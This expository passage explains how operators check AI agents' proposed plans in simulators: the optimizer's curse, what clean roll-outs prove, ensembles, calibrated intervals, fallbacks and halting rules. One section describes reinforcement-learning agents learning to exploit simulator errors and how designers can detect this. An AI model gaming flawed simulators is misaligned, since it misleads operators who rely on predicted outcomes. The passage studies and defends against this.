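The more candidates are compared, the more the best simulated score tends to overstate that candidate's true value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for candidates with equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the best of three looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is, and the best of ten looks 1.54 better. The same calculation gives 2.51 for the best of 100. If ten train plans would each cause 40 minutes of delay and the simulated totals have a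 standard deviation of 5 minutes, the lowest simulated total will typically be about 32 minutes. With 100 plans, it will be about 27.

The bias does harm when the operator compares the winning plan with something other than equally good plans, such as doing nothing. Operators often know the outcome of doing nothing best, because they have seen it many times. If ten proposals are really no better than doing nothing, the best-scoring one will still look 1.54 standard deviations better on average, and the operator will act for no reason. The same problem arises if the operator uses a fixed limit and accepts any plan that keeps every line below 100% in simulation, because a longer list of candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck.

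Real differences between the candidates reduce the bias, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in their simulation. With three candidates whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, and the best candidate scores highest 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.21 standard deviations and the best candidate scores highest 92% of the time.

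Shared errors also reduce the bias from picking the candidate that looks best. Suppose two equally good candidates are each as likely to look too good as too bad, by the same amount. If their errors are independent, at least one looks too good 75% of the time, and the operator picks one that does. If their errors are the same because both depend on the same weather forecast, the chosen candidate looks too good only 50% of the time. Choosing between them then adds no bias, though both results can still be wrong if the forecast is.

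Scores from random roll-outs contain sampling noise, so the candidate with the highest score tends to have a score that is too high. An operator can remove this bias with little extra computation by running the winner again with new random numbers and using only the second score. The new score will still be too high if the simulator overestimates that candidate, because the same error affects every run. *Second Thoughts* (2026) uses fresh roll-outs in this way. It compares a planner's proposal with repeated roll-outs, from the same state, of what the agent would have done anyway. The spread of the repeated runs shows how much of an apparent advantage could be chance.

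For the error that remains, Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates sceptically and mixing them with what one knew before. If true values vary around a mean $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, and the estimates have error variance $\sigma^2$, the corrected value in the normal case is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\tilde v-m)$$

If comparable plans have caused 40 minutes of delay on average and both standard deviations are 5 minutes, a predicted delay of 32 minutes should be adjusted to 36. Ben-Haim asks where these distributions come from, which is a fair objection to using the formula for a new kind of decision. A control room that has logged its predictions and their outcomes for a year can reasonably estimate the distributions from those records.

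Ben-Haim's alternative doesn't use probabilities. The operator sets a minimum acceptable result and picks the candidate that would still meet it under the largest error. Suppose the minimum score is 6. Candidate A scores 10 with a typical error of 4, and candidate B scores 9 with a typical error of 2. A still meets the minimum if its error is no more than its typical size, and B if its error is no more than one and a half times its typical size, so B is the safer choice despite its lower score. Grid stress tests measure the same kind of margin.

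### What 300 clean roll-outs prove

An operator may care more about avoiding a rare disaster than about the average. Suppose 300 independent roll-outs of a plan all end without a failure. If the plan's simulated failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing this is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls below 5% when

$$p>1-0.05^{1/300}\approx\frac{3}{300}=1\%$$

If 300 simulated runs produce no failures, the simulated failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. If one of the 300 runs fails, the upper limit rises from about 1% to about 1.6%.

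The simulation runs have to differ in ways that could affect the outcome. A grid simulator without randomness gives the same result all 300 times if the inputs are the same, so the runs count as only one piece of evidence. If all 300 runs use the same wind forecast, they don't test what happens when that forecast is wrong.

Choosing among several plans weakens the result further. A plan with a true simulated failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. If an agent proposes ten such plans, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%, and the operator will prefer that one. After choosing from ten plans, the operator can claim with 95% confidence only that the chosen plan's simulated failure rate is below about 1.8%.

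The results so far apply only to the simulator. With a per-step simulator error of $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 12 steps, the real failure rate can exceed the simulated one by up to 11.4 percentage points. The 300 clean runs still allow a simulated failure rate of up to 1%, so the real rate could be up to about 12%. Running 3 million roll-outs would reduce the 1% to almost nothing but would not change the 11.4 points. Once the simulator's error is the larger of the two, comparing predictions with real outcomes is a better use of time than running more roll-outs.

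### When the agent was trained in the same simulator

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works in the simulator, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong. If simulated batteries recharge too quickly, an agent can learn to rely on them. A look-ahead check in the same simulator repeats the error, so the plan passes. The optimizer's curse also applies to far more options than the operator sees. The operator may see five proposals, but the agent arrived at them by trying perhaps millions of actions in training and keeping those that scored best.

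Jiang and colleagues isolated this effect in an experiment. They estimated models from 2, 5, 10 or 20 observations of each action in each state, found the best policy in each model for a range of planning horizons, and scored each policy in both the estimated model and the true problem. As the horizon grew, scores kept improving in the estimated model, but in the true problem they improved at first and then got worse. Beyond that point, further gains in the estimated model came from fitting its errors. Checking these policies only in the model that produced them would have missed the decline.

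Newer tests with learned models find that model error can have little effect. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards for a trained policy that swings up a two-part pendulum and found little difference over 30 test episodes. The paper attributes this to the short horizon and to replanning at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured the gap for several planners that steer a simulated robot past hazards. Every planner received less reward than it predicted, by about 2.1 with a 10-step horizon and 2.5 with a 30-step horizon. Much of this gap was to be expected, because the method used to fit the value estimate tends to produce optimistic values. A planner that follows the model's gradients might be especially likely to exploit the model's errors. Used alone, such a planner was the least over-optimistic at 10 steps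 but the most over-optimistic at 20 and 30, though the planners differed little. A version that combined gradients with random sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone did.

An agent does not always exploit its simulator's flaws badly, but a designer has to measure whether it does. One way is to compare how far the agent's actions and human operators' actions fall short of the results the simulator predicted. If the shortfall is much larger for the agent's actions, the agent has probably learned to exploit the simulator's flaws.

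A check in the training simulator can still catch an agent's mistakes, because the agent's network chooses quickly and often chooses badly even by the simulator's standards. The agent that won the 2022 grid competition survived much longer when a program simulated its top 25 switching actions before choosing one, although it had trained in the same simulator. But this kind of check cannot show where the simulator differs from the real world.

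### Remedies and what each leaves uncovered

Designers can train several models on different samples of the data and see where they disagree. Sikchi and colleagues score a plan by

$$\text{average score}-\beta\times\text{standard deviation of the scores}$$

across such an ensemble, where a larger $\beta$ makes the choice more cautious. If five models give plan A scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 4, its average is 8 and its standard deviation 2. Plan B averages 7.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With $\beta=1$, A drops to 6 and B wins with 7.4. This works well where data are scarce, since models tend to disagree there. It fails where they are all wrong in the same way. Neural networks that all learn from one patient's habits may agree that insulin raises glucose, and no ensemble will show a relay that its data never included.

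A second simulator built by a different team with different methods is less likely to make the same mistakes as the first. Its errors also didn't affect which proposal was selected, so it provides a fresh check on that proposal. The AC calculation provided such a check when it rejected most of the topologies found with a simplified load-flow model. If two simulators each miss 10% of dangerous proposals and their misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous proposals get past both. But if 5% of dangerous proposals depend on something absent from both simulators, such as soft sand that their shared terrain map shows as firm, at least 5% get through. Two simulators that use the same forecast, map or sensor readings are only partly independent. When they disagree, the operator has to decide which one to believe, possibly within a minute.

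Calibrated intervals replace a single prediction with a range based on past errors. Suppose operators have 99 past predictions of peak loading and know how far the true peak exceeded each one. If the next case resembles the past ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so there is a 95% chance that it will not exceed the 95th smallest past error. If that error is 0.03, the range for a plan with a predicted peak of 0.96 extends up to 0.99. Operators can use this method without knowing why the simulator is wrong. If all the past predictions are for plans that operators chose, the range also accounts for the optimizer's curse, because those plans went through the same selection.

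However, the guarantee holds only on average over many cases, so all the misses could fall on stormy days, when accuracy matters most. The guarantee also lapses when conditions change, including when the agent is updated, because a new version may propose actions unlike any in the record. The record doesn't cover rejected candidates either, so the operator can trust the interval for a familiar kind of action but has little basis for trusting one for an unusual alternative.

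A fallback action limits the harm from a wrong prediction without making the prediction more accurate. A rover can stop, a patient can return to the old pump settings, and a grid operator can restore the standard topology. A fallback also helps when every proposal is poor. Alrasheed and colleagues used a world model to choose among eight actions proposed by a robot's policy, which raised success from 65% to 77% on familiar tasks. On tasks with new objects or motions, success stayed near zero with or without this step because the policy had proposed nothing useful. A fallback from outside the policy's proposals might have prevented harm in those cases.

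The fallback has to remain available at every point in the plan. A rover can stop before it enters loose sand, but stopping won't free it once its wheels have sunk. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so controllers learn to give clearances that stay safe without further instructions. If the fallback takes time to work, like the gas turbines that needed ten minutes in 2011, the operator has to use it before the trouble is certain. The belief that the fallback is safe often comes from the same simulator, so operators should prefer one they have used successfully in practice.

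The last remedy is to compare each real outcome with its prediction and halt the plan when they differ too much. This keeps errors from building up because every new roll-out starts from a measured state. In Alrasheed and colleagues' tests, having the robot observe each step's result and replan raised success from 23% to 30% with five-step roll-outs and from 36% to 52% with thirty-step ones. Observation therefore helped more when the roll-outs were long enough to reach the goal, but it could not make up for roll-outs that were too short.

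Setting the threshold is difficult. If prediction errors are normally distributed and independent, a rule that halts at three standard deviations gives a false alarm in 0.27% of steps. With 288 five-minute steps a day, more than half of all days would have at least one false alarm, and operators may begin to ignore them. A looser threshold lets real problems develop for longer. A slow drift can stay below either threshold while the plan goes wrong, so the program should also track accumulated error. Halting also works only on measured quantities, and it comes too late for a payment that has gone through or a cascade that finishes within 78 seconds. For such actions, the operator has to demand a wider margin before approving them.
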